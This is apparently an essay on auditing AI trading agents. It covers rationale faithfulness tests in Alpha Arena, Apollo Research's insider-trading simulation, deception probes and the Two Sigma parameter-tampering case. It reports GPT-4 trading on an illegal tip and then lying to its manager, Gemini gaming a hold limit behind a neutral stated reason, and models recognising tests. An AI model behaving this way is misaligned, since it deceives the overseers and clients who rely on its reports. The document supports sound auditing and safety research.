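A rationale posted before the outcome is known has some value as evidence because nobody can later rewrite it to fit the result, but it does not prove that the stated reasons led to the purchase. Language models write their output in sequence, and Claude's published order lists the direction, leverage and quantity before the justification. If Nof1 kept the fields in their original sequence, the justification cannot have influenced those choices. The longer reasoning came first and could have influenced them, but finding out whether it did requires an experiment.

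### Misread data and contradicted plans

In early trial runs, Nof1 listed market data from newest to oldest and said so in the prompt. Several models still read the lists as oldest to newest, which would make a falling price look like a rising one. The error went away when Nof1 reversed the lists. A rationale based on this misreading could still be faithful, since the apparently rising price would be the model's actual reason for buying. An auditor who read the rationale without the prompt would find nothing wrong.

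Models also had trouble applying their own trading plans and sometimes overrode them, so a published plan is an uncertain guide to what a model will do next. A small Qwen model that had bought at 4,463.7 planned to take a 0.5% profit but set the target at 4,477.47, when a 0.5% gain would have been about 4,486. Its later output flagged the mismatch and expressed hesitation, and it held instead of selling. GPT-5 wrote an exit condition that used the phrase "EMA20 reclaim" and later expressed uncertainty about how to apply it. In trial runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans and closed positions early more often than the other models did.

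One experimental version of the software limited models to three holds in a row and prompted them for a one-line thought with each action. Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then issued a command to change its trading plan, with a neutral one-line thought as the reason, and went back to holding. Anyone who read only that thought would not have known that the limit was the real reason. Nof1 calls this rule-gaming, but a single episode is not enough to show deliberate concealment.

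### The operator's instructions and the models' tendencies

Nof1's instructions partly explain how the models traded. In early runs, the models traded so often that fees dominated the results, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require exit plans, encourage fewer and larger positions, introduce leverage, and tie the size of a position to the model's stated confidence. Claude's $67,000 purchase fits those instructions, but Claude cited only the market when justifying it.

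All six models got the same prompt, so the differences between them must have other causes, such as the models themselves or chance. Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, and GPT-5 reported the lowest. Reported confidence seemed unrelated to how well the models traded.

Nof1's prompt tied position size to confidence, so Qwen's large positions may have come from applying that rule to a model that habitually reports high confidence. Without the rule, Qwen might have taken ordinary positions. Sina's article *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) likewise notes that Season 1 cannot separate the models' own habits from the effect of the risk rules in the prompt.

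To separate them, an examiner would vary the prompt and see which habits persist. Nof1 partly did this in Season 1.5, which ran from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares in four parallel contests, and each model had $10,000 per contest. Sina describes the four contests as a baseline, one with strict stop-losses, one in which the models could see their rivals' results, and one with looser leverage limits.

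Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the combined portfolio lost about a third of its money, according to a Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 12.11% across all four contests. Its widely quoted gain of 34.59% comes from the contest in which it could see its rivals. In that contest, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen 1,418 under the same prompt.

Claude mostly bet on rising prices in both Season 1 and Season 1.5, even though the assets and rules changed, which is some evidence that the tendency comes from the model. Qwen traded more often in Season 1.5 than in Season 1, when it made only 43 trades. The cause is unclear because the assets, the market and the prompts all changed between the seasons. Comparing the four contests within Season 1.5 would involve fewer such changes, but each model ran only once in each contest, and the same model can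 answer the same prompt differently.

Much of what looks like a model's appetite for risk can come from a rule set by its operator. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) tested language-model traders on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares from early 2024. When they switched GPT-4o-mini and Grok-4 from full to partial allocation of the capital, returns fell from 29.6% to 12.5%, and the largest peak-to-trough loss shrank from 12.1% to 5.0%.

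Nof1 reports that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt altered the models' behaviour, though it gives no figures for the size of the effect. An explanation of an Alpha Arena trade is therefore incomplete without the system prompt. Sina reports that Nof1 archived the prompts, reasoning and orders from Season 1.5 for public inspection.

Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 is now training its own models for financial markets, according to SUI Group, which co-led a $15 million investment in the company in May 2026. Nof1 could examine the parameters and training data of its own models.

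### Citing news and acting on it

Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, looked at which sources models mention in their rationales. They ran 21 language models for 50 trading days, from August to October 2025, using live prices and news but simulated trades. In the stock test, each model divided its money among 15 American shares and cash. In the prediction-market test, each model bet on ten Polymarket questions, such as whether the United States would enter a recession.

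Another language model then read each rationale and recorded whether it mentioned current holdings, past prices or news. News was the most common source in both markets, followed by past prices, and many rationales mentioned more than one source. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents rely more on news in the prediction market and emphasise price trends in the stock market.

The labels show what the agents wrote about, which may differ from what they relied on. In late August, large technology shares rallied, and the agents' average cash holding fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. GPT-4.1's stated reason for buying more Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta was strong earnings and positive analyst sentiment. Prices were rising and the news was good, so an agent that followed only prices could have made the same purchases and given the same reason.

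Yu and colleagues also checked whether the agents were guessing at random by recalculating their returns as if each allocation had taken effect some days late. Delays reduced returns by up to about 2% in the prediction market. In the stock market, a two-day delay improved returns by 0.03%. The prediction-market result suggests that the agents responded to current information, but it cannot show whether that information was news or prices, because a delay makes both out of date.

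### Changing the cited fact

The earlier earnings test, which changes one fact and reruns the model, would show whether cited news affected a trade. A language model may answer differently each time, so the examiner has to run both versions of the prompt many times. Suppose an agent puts an average of 12% of a portfolio into Nvidia over 100 runs and cites earnings above forecasts. If changing only "above" to "below" in the saved prompt lowers the average to 5% over another 100 runs, the earnings report mattered. If the average falls only to 11.8%, the agent would have bought the shares anyway.

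To control for prompt sensitivity, the examiner should also run a version that rewords the earnings report without changing its meaning. If rewording alone lowers the weight to 8%, a fall to 7% after the real change is weak evidence that the report's content affected the allocation. An unchanged weight can also be misleading, because a second favourable article may have been enough to prompt the purchase by itself.

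An examiner should also alter facts that the rationale leaves out. For Claude's bitcoin trade, changing the four-hour MACD reading could show whether it influenced the decision even though Claude didn't mention it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and co-authors found that misleading cues in a prompt could sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. That same year, Tamera Lanham and co-authors tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes.

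*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) came close to such a test with trading agents. It uses TradeArena, a simulator in which a separate risk layer cuts any position that breaks its limits. Five models each made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. The prompt included an accurate report of recent cuts in one condition, false figures in the same format in another, and no report in a third.

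| Model | Accurate report | False report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 89% | 101% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 109% | 117% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 110% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 107% | 102% | 102% |

The figures are the share of the portfolio that each model proposed to commit late in the test, before any cuts. Four of the five proposed to commit less with an accurate report than with none, and Gemini changed most. But each combination had only one run, and once two runs had made different trades, their later prompts also differed in holdings and past results. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a whole series of reports, but not whether any one report changed a trade or whether the models credited the reports in their rationales.

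Asking people to read the rationales cannot replace these experiments. *AlphaQuanter* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a language-model trader with an explicit table of rewards, such as +1 for buying before a strong rise and −0.75 for holding. It reports that human evaluators judged the trader's use of evidence more faithful. But as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, readers can judge only whether an explanation is plausible. The training also penalised reasoning that was too long or too short, so the training objective directly shaped how the reasoning looked.

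### From reasoning to decision to order

An agent can go wrong between its reasoning and its decision, or between its decision and the order it sends. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured both kinds of error in a poker simulator. The agents had to write their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in as a share of the pot after paying it), a rule, a decision, and then an action for the software to carry out. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

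The agents' actions nearly always matched their stated decisions, contradicting them in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When a simple program inferred the decision from Haiku's free text, the apparent contradiction rate was 26.4%, mostly because the text mentioned several possible actions and the program picked the wrong one. An auditor who extracts plans from a trader's prose could make the same mistake.

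The reasoning was less reliable. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning against pot odds of 16.7%, restated the rule, which required a raise, and then called because its hand had only "marginal strength". About a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify were of this kind, and the rest were poor estimates or borderline cases. Of Haiku's 218 misapplications of the rule, 99.5% were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically reduced misapplications from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so the operator's wording was partly responsible. DeepSeek rarely made this mistake.

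In Alpha Arena the models also output their orders in a fixed format, so a mismatch is probably more likely earlier, between the reasoning and the decision, such as in the step from "strong momentum" to buying bitcoin worth 6.5 times the account. The caution that Haiku showed at poker may not carry over to trading. Consistency is also limited evidence that the stated reasoning led to the action, because an agent that chose an action first and then wrote reasoning to match would get a perfect score.

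When an agent works in stages, its final trade may not follow from the reasons given at earlier stages. Li and colleagues compared language-model traders with 19 people who received information in a similar order. The people's early decisions mostly matched their final ones, while the models' intermediate decisions often differed sharply from the final trade. It is reasonable to change a decision in response to new information, but an auditor should not treat a report from the analyst stage as the reason for a trade decided at a later stage.

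### Two share classes and one bet

In another TradeArena experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro allocated money among 51 American stocks every hour for 40 trading hours. The list included two classes of shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and their returns had a correlation of 0.994. At one point GPT-5.5 proposed putting a combined 160% of the portfolio in the two. Its rationale treated each as a separate stock with good momentum. It also proposed putting 160% in the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron, whose returns had a correlation of 0.905.

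Xue calls this a correlation blind spot, in which a model gives a plausible reason for each stock but does not account for the stocks moving together. The rationales seldom mentioned correlation or diversification. Finding the problem requires looking at the whole allocation. Checking each sentence against the data would not reveal it, because both classes of Alphabet shares could have had good momentum.

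Xue also counts how often the risk layer cut the models' positions, but this is weaker evidence. The layer limited each stock to 8% and restricted turnover, so it would have cut two unrelated stocks at 80% each as severely as the two Alphabet classes. It made 2,924 cuts for GPT-5.5 and 1,200 for Gemini, but 2,040 for a buy-and-hold portfolio. A better test would replace one Alphabet class with an unrelated stock that had the same recent gains. If GPT-5.5 still allocated 160% to the pair, its allocations would not be accounting for correlation.

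After the cuts, the approved weight for the Alphabet pair was 9.5%. Momentum may explain why GPT-5.5 chose the shares, but the operator's limits almost entirely determined the size of the final holding.

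## An insider-trading simulation in which the agent hid its reason

An auditor usually can't check a language model's stated reason for a trade against the real one, because the auditor doesn't know the real one. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023), Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied a reason itself. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for an invented firm and gave the model an illegal tip about one of them. GPT-4 usually bought the share and gave its manager a different reason.

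### The tip, the trade and the report

Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes a simulation, with no link to the real world, in which GPT-4 played Alpha, the trading system of a firm called WhiteStone. GPT-4 could request market analysis, message colleagues and place orders. It reasoned in a private scratchpad and wrote a separate explanation of each trade for its manager, Amy.

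Live Science's *ChatGPT will lie, cheat and use insider trading when under pressure* lists three sources of pressure. Amy wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed a much stronger quarter, Alpha's search for low- and medium-risk trades failed, and a colleague forecast a downturn. Alpha then received news of an unannounced merger, along with a warning that management disapproved of trading on such information.

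*An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users* (Hogg, 2023) describes a demonstration that Apollo showed at the UK's AI Safety Summit that November. Alpha first rejected the trade as too risky. After more messages about the firm's survival, it decided that not acting was the greater risk and bought the shares. It told Amy that it had relied on market information and internal discussion. When she asked directly whether it had known about the merger, it falsely said no.

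The researchers sampled 300 runs. According to *GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, GPT-4 bought the tipped share in about 75% of them and hid the tip in about 78% of those cases. When asked afterwards, it denied having known about the merger in about 88% of the cases where it had hidden the tip. About half of all runs therefore ended in a trade, a misleading report and a denial.

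| Version of the scenario | Traded on the tip | Hid the tip, among those trades | Hidden trades, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 78% | 59% |
| Instructions discouraging illegal trades | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| No email about the firm's poor results | 10% | 61% | 6% |

Hidden trades fell from 59% to 8% of all runs when the researchers forbade the trade. The 95% figure covers only the few runs in which GPT-4 traded anyway, so it doesn't show that forbidding the trade made GPT-4 more deceptive. Accounts differ on whether any change stopped the behaviour completely. The DeepLearning.AI summary reports no illegal trades once the researchers removed all the pressure, while Live Science reports that no version eliminated the behaviour. The researchers' other variations included removing the scratchpad and changing the risk of getting caught.

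The researchers wrote every message Alpha received, so they could check its report against a known cause. Some scratchpads also contained an explicit plan to mention "only the public market data". This goes beyond the ordinary unfaithful rationales in Alpha Arena, where a model might omit a factor without planning to hide it.

The tip explains why Alpha chose that share, but it was only part of the cause. Removing the email about poor results cut the rate of illegal trades from 75% to 10%. A full answer to Amy would have mentioned both the tip and the pressure she had applied.

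### Later models in the same scenario

Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues report that they initially failed to replicate the trading part of this result but later succeeded, in *Chat Bankman-Fried*, a Bank of Italy study of financial misconduct by language models. OpenAI's o1-preview seemed to have stronger guardrails than the other models.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the scenario on seven models with public parameters, under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure. They compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the trade and reported it.

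| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip, among those trades | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when asked, among those reports | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived more often mainly because they traded on the tip more often. Similarly, single agents made the trade in 22.1% of runs when the risk of detection was high and 45.4% when it was low, but they hid the reason for about nine in ten of those trades in both cases. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that rarely commits misconduct will report its misconduct honestly.

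Further training on general examples of honesty, none involving trading, reduced the share of single-agent runs that ended in sustained deception from 31% to 16%. A second stage of training, which moved each model's word choices closer to those of a small honesty-trained model, reduced it to 6%. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current systems. Apollo Research wrote in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was falling in leading models. It also found that reinforcement learning made models more inclined to do whatever they believed their grader would reward, which could explain some of the improvement.

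### A scenario built to produce the behaviour

Critics can object that Apollo designed the scenario to get this result. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, acknowledged that the team had to look for the behavior (BBC, *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*). Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, adds that the prompt gave GPT-4 its role and goal, so the model may have been continuing a story whose direction the researchers had set.

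Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario for two recent models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each preferred a concealing answer to a truthful one before it wrote anything. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she did. This is evidence that the chance to mislead her affected the answer. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question, and one phrasing reduced it to 8 points in Gemma and 1 in Qwen.

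Telling Alpha to maximise quarterly returns strengthened Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip protected the gains and by 3 points when hiding it would forfeit them. Qwen's figures were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have weakened the preference in the second case. The instruction changed their behaviour, but the change did not consistently serve the stated goal. Shkolnikov treats this result as exploratory because the models did not reliably register which answer would cost money.

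The objection seriously weakens any estimate of how often trading agents deceive their managers in practice. It matters less to an auditor deciding whether to trust a stated rationale, because one well-documented false rationale is enough to show that rationales need checking. Real firms also give their agents a role and a profit target, and send them messages about poor results.

### When a model recognises the test

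Another possibility is that the model doesn't take the scenario as real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a model told to play Alpha may be writing fiction, with no intention of misleading a real person. Their evidence comes from MASK, a set of test prompts that give models a reason to lie. Larger, newer models mostly judged these prompts unlikely to occur in real use, but judged far more prompts from real applications to be realistic. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such a test prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

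Asking a model whether a scenario is realistic may itself lead it to identify the scenario as a test, so these answers do not prove that it had detected the test while responding. But Apollo Research reported in March 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often detected when it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects scrutiny, or worse because it is playing along with a plot about insider trading. Honest reporting in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the same agent will report honestly in live trading. An auditor could make the test more realistic by adding one false message to a day of the firm's real inputs, although a capable model might still notice it.

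### Training a probe to detect deception

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three co-authors at Apollo used the scenario to test whether linear probes could identify deceptive reports from a model's activations. Linear probes are simple classifiers, and the researchers trained them on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters are public.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the training method on a smaller Llama model. They presented each of 306 true statements twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. They cut off the last five words of each statement so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The remaining words were identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations had to come from the instruction.

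A logistic regression then learns to tell the two versions apart. For each word or part of a word, it computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations at one layer, after rescaling, and w and b come from training. The probe's score for a whole response is the average over its words. To turn scores into alarms, an analyst runs the probe on honest text and sets a threshold that only a chosen share of it exceeds, such as 1%.

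Apollo trained its probes on simple examples like these, so the insider-trading reports tested whether the probes would work in an unfamiliar setting. Of the probe types Apollo tried, including some based on sparse autoencoder features, logistic regression best separated deceptive responses from text unrelated to deception.

### Catch rates and false alarms

A probe can rank cases well and still miss many lies at a strict threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, a probe for falsification scored a random deceptive case above a random honest one about 98% of the time. It caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe used activations recorded while another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, processed their transcripts. It therefore could not measure Gemini's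 own computation during the deception.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got better results with larger, non-linear probes and 163,016 training transcripts. They used two models that both denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the honest ones, even though the transcripts had the same structure.

These rates could still produce many false alarms in a firm where lies are rare. If 100 of 10,000 denials were lies, the probe would flag 94 lies and 297 honest denials, so about three in four alarms would be false.

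Probes can also learn to detect something other than dishonesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested several of Apollo's probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. A probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions ranked the correct answer as more truthful only 17% of the time, and one trained on role-play did so 39% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. These probes were partly tracking whether an answer followed instructions, and a probe with this fault could fail to flag a trading agent that hid a tip because its operator had told it to.

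The researchers' own probe passed this test after being trained partly on true answers that broke instructions, so better training data can remove at least the known faults. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best choice depends on the type of deception. It suggests that a universal detector is unlikely to exist.

### An alarm without a reason

A high score on Alpha's report would give Amy grounds to distrust the report, but it would not reveal the merger, because the score could be just as high if Alpha were hiding a calculation error or an order from another manager. A low score would not prove that the stated reason was correct, because a model can give a wrong reason without representing it as false.

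The score may not measure the cause of the deception. When Bajwa and Poesio added their probe directions to the model's activations to make it more deceptive, the direction that best detected deception was not the one that changed behaviour most. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise found that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it.

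Probes may also miss deception by omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues train theirs to detect statements that the model believes to be false, and exclude statements that are misleading but true. If Alpha wrote that market trends favoured the share, that might well be true. Its later denial that it knew about the merger is plainly false, so an auditor using such a probe should ask the model directly whether it knew and score the answer.

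### What the inputs would have shown

An auditor with a complete log could catch Alpha without a probe. In Shkolnikov's reconstruction, the tip is an ordinary message in the model's input, followed by the purchase and then by Amy's question, so the auditor could find the message and compare it with Alpha's denial. In the version that Onyame and colleagues used, the public recommendation was to hold, so the auditor would also have reason to doubt any claim that public analysis had favoured buying.

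The log shows that Alpha received the tip, but not that the tip caused the trade. The auditor can test whether it did by rerunning the model without the tip, as in the earlier test of cited news. The auditor can then rerun it without Amy's email to measure the effect of the pressure. These tests need recorded inputs and a working copy of the agent, but no access to its activations.

An auditor who uses a probe after the event also needs the log, because they have to run the recorded text through the model again to obtain the activations. The probe is more useful when the log is inconclusive, as with the two models that denied having a hidden goal. A firm could also run a probe continuously to choose which reports people should check.

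To be useful, a log has to include the results of the agent's data requests and, if several agents work together, the messages between them. Even this log would miss the tip if an employee heard about the merger by phone and raised the share's forecast by hand, because the agent's inputs would include the higher forecast but not the reason for it.

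## Two Sigma: what records of models and parameters can show

Between November 2021 and August 2023, a modeller at the New York hedge fund Two Sigma made unapproved changes to 14 models that were trading clients' money. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), set out the case in a settlement order in January 2025. Two Sigma had the code, the parameters, the data and the staff who built the models, all of which an outside auditor usually lacks, but it still took almost two years to find the changes.

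### Locked code, open parameters

The weakness was in how the firm stored model parameters. According to Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal*, the code for live trading was kept in a secure file called the Jar, which only the engineering team could update. As the models needed more parameters, researchers began storing them in a separate database called celFS. Researchers and various other staff could read and overwrite that database, so they could change how a live model behaved without changing its code.

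Employees had recognised the problem by March 2019 and warned senior management. Several people, including a co-founder, proposed solutions, but the firm could not agree on one. In January 2022 a senior engineer wrote that it was "dangerous to allow this". That June an employee accidentally overwrote several models' parameters. The firm reversed the error before the market opened, then allowed only certain engineers write access and made everyone else request changes in writing.

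The written requests did not prevent the modeller's changes. The modeller made some changes undetected and filed requests for others, knowing, according to the SEC, that nobody would examine the substance of those requests. Two Sigma began monitoring the database only in August 2023, and then found the alterations.

### How a decorrelation parameter changes a holding

The modeller changed what the SEC calls decorrelation parameters. Decorrelation removes from one model's forecast the part that other models already supply, so that a firm adding up forecasts from many models doesn't count the same evidence twice. For example, if two models have both learned that stocks with rising earnings tend to do well, adding their forecasts without this correction overstates the case for buying such a stock.

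In an invented version, the firm's existing models forecast that a stock will return 2% more than cash. A new model, using much the same evidence, forecasts 2.3%. The firm multiplies the existing forecast by a decorrelation parameter and subtracts the result from the new forecast. With the parameter at 1, the new model adds 0.3 percentage points, and the combined forecast is 2.3%. If the firm lowers the parameter to 0.1, the new model adds 2.1 points, and the combined forecast rises to 4.1%. Under the risk settings in the earlier Markowitz example, the holding is twice the forecast, so the portfolio's weight in the stock rises from 4.6% to 8.2% even though the firm has learned nothing new about the company.

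A client who saw only the 8.2% could not have told this apart from a new model with a strong forecast. Poor results would not necessarily have revealed it either. Global Trading reports that the changes left some funds and accounts more than $400 million better off and others $165 million worse off. Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation and agreed to a $90 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty also settled a separate charge that the firm had made departing staff declare they had filed no complaint with a government agency.

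### The charges against Jian Wu

In September 2025 the SEC sued Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma modeller, over the changes. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Wu claimed that the models produced unique forecasts while altering them so that they in effect replicated the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, published the same day by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, received about $23 million in pay for the year as a result, and made further changes to hide the earlier ones after the firm discovered the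 scheme.

Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex Two Sigma quant charged with fraud by federal prosecutors* (2025) describes a December 2023 court filing in which Wu blamed the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* noted at the time that the allegations were unproven. News outlets had reported no trial, plea or settlement by early December 2026.

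The two sides disagree about permission and blame, but they seem to agree that the parameters changed. Wu's petition refers to "the changes that petitioner made" and argues that no policy covered them. Anyone trying to explain a position needs to know about the change, whether or not it was permitted. Suppose a client had asked in 2022 why a fund held so much of one stock. An employee relying on the models' documentation could have sincerely answered that several models had independently found reasons to buy, even though, if the SEC is right, some of those models were duplicating one another.

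More sophisticated explanation methods, such as SHAP, would not have revealed that one parameter differed from the value the firm had approved. SHAP values for the approved version would have described a forecast that the firm was no longer using. Values for the live version would have described the right forecast, but the analyst would still have had to compare records to find the discrepancy.

The SEC's announcements about the case give totals for clients and the number of models but name no stocks, so an outsider cannot use them to explain any single position.

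### The contents of a decision record

An examiner must be able to replay a decision to compare what the system did with what it should have done. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) argues that a replay must state which conditions it holds fixed. There are many such conditions, and losing the record of even one can spoil the replay.

| What to keep | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
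| Inputs as the system received them, with timestamps | Data vendors correct figures later, and a corrected figure may not have existed at the time of the trade |
| Model version, with a fingerprint of its files | The firm may have replaced the model since |
| All parameters, wherever the firm stores them | Two Sigma's code could stay the same while its models changed |
| Random seed and sampling settings | Some models draw random numbers when they decide |
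| The model's raw output | It separates the forecast from everything that happened afterwards |
| Optimiser settings | Risk aversion, trading costs and the risk matrix turn the forecast into a target weight |
| Limits that were binding | A cap can fix the size of a holding |
| Human overrides and approvals | No model can reproduce a decision that a person made |
| Orders and completed trades | The market may not have filled the order |

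A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string, so an examiner can confirm that two copies are identical by comparing their fingerprints. The Jar's fingerprint would have stayed the same after each change to celFS, so the parameters need a fingerprint too. Khatchadourian points out that a fingerprint can show that something changed but not what changed. The firm therefore has to keep the contents as well.

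The last row of the table is easy to neglect. *AStockArena* (2026), a test of language-model traders, establishes what each agent did by subtracting the number of shares it held before each decision from the number it held afterwards. It does not rely on the agents' reports or orders, because both may differ from the outcome in the account. If a fund orders 1,000 shares but can buy only 400, its holding differs from the one its model chose.

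Countries differ on which of these items a firm must keep by law, but a full replay needs all of them, in usable order. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether 44 records of language-model agents developing trading strategies were in usable order. They had a language model search for specified pieces of evidence, and separately checked whether the records were enough to rerun the tests on each strategy and reconstruct the decision to accept or reject it.

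| Form of the record | Evidence found | Decisions replayed |
|---|---|---|
| Files arranged by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files without the arrangement | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The zeros are partly due to strict scoring, since a replay counted only if every part succeeded. The researchers had also designed the arrangement they were testing. Even so, the middle row is a warning to a firm that keeps everything on a disk and assumes it can organize the files if a regulator asks for them.

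### Keeping the old model

A firm that updates its model and discards the old one can no longer replay its past decisions, even if the two versions seem equally good. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) demonstrated this with a credit model simpler than most trading systems, a logistic regression on five facts about an applicant, with no randomness. Han fitted one version to 5,808 past applications and a refreshed version to 7,745, with the same code and thresholds, and ran both on 1,937 other applications. Their overall accuracy was almost identical, but 23 decisions changed.

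In one of these cases, the old version gave a risk score of 0.5580 and denied the loan because the threshold for denial was 0.55. The refreshed version gave 0.5488 and referred the application to a person. Each version returned exactly the same score every time Han ran it, so an auditor with only the refreshed version would have got a repeatable but wrong account of the denial. With the old version, Han could reproduce the decision and test the stated reasons for it by changing three of the applicant's details one at a time. Each change brought the score below the threshold, as expected from those reasons.

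All 23 changed decisions had started close to a threshold. Trading systems also have thresholds. Under the TradingMoE study's conversion rule, a forecast of 0.21% leads to a purchase and one of 0.19% does not, so a routine refresh could erase the explanation for a whole position.

### Swapping one component at a time

An examiner can also use replay to find what caused a change between two decisions, by rerunning the first decision with one component replaced by its later version and measuring how much the result changes. Khatchadourian recommends changing a single component and holding the cases and conditions fixed.

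Suppose a fund held 2% of its portfolio in a stock on Monday and 5% on Tuesday. Its system multiplies a signal by a coefficient to get a forecast, and the optimiser sets the holding at twice the forecast, up to a cap. Overnight, new data raised the signal from 1 to 2, somebody raised the coefficient from 1% to 1.5%, and the risk committee raised the cap from 4% to 5%. With complete records, the examiner can run the system on all eight combinations of the old and new values.

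| Signal | Coefficient | Cap | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Monday | Monday | 2% |
| Tuesday | Monday | Monday | 4% |
| Monday | Tuesday | Monday | 3% |
| Monday | Monday | Tuesday | 2% |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Monday | 4% |
| Tuesday | Monday | Tuesday | 4% |
| Monday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 3% |
| Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | 5% |

If an examiner swaps the signal first, then the coefficient, then the cap, the weight goes from 2% to 4%, stays at 4%, and rises to 5%. The coefficient appears to have had no effect, because Monday's cap still held the weight at 4% when it was swapped. If the examiner swaps the cap before the coefficient, the cap appears to have had no effect and the coefficient accounts for the final percentage point. A firm that wanted to play down an unapproved change to the coefficient could therefore pick the first order without reporting any incorrect numbers.

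One remedy is to average over all six orders, which gives the components' Shapley values. The signal gets 1.83 percentage points, the coefficient 0.83 and the cap 0.33, adding up to the full 3 points. But the average treats the components alike, and an investigator may have a narrower question, such as what the client would have held without the unapproved change. To answer that, the investigator should start from Tuesday's settings and restore only Monday's coefficient. The weight falls to 4%, so the change added one point.

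Restoring only Monday's cap also brings the weight down to 4%. The last percentage point needed both changes, so a report that attributed a full point to each would count it twice. Because of such interactions, publishing the whole table is safer than publishing one sequence of changes. Eight runs take little computing, but ten components would need 1,024, and some combinations may not run, for instance if Tuesday's model needs a column that is missing from Monday's data.

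The same method applies to Two Sigma. Estimating how the altered parameters affected clients requires working out what the funds would have held with the approved ones. That requires the approved values, the altered values and the date of each change, along with the data and the other models' forecasts for every day in between.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An examiner can rely on a record only if nobody has rewritten it. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats a log that anyone can edit as no evidence. The indictment alleges that Wu altered parameters a second time to conceal the first changes. If so, an examiner who copied the database after that would have found the later values.

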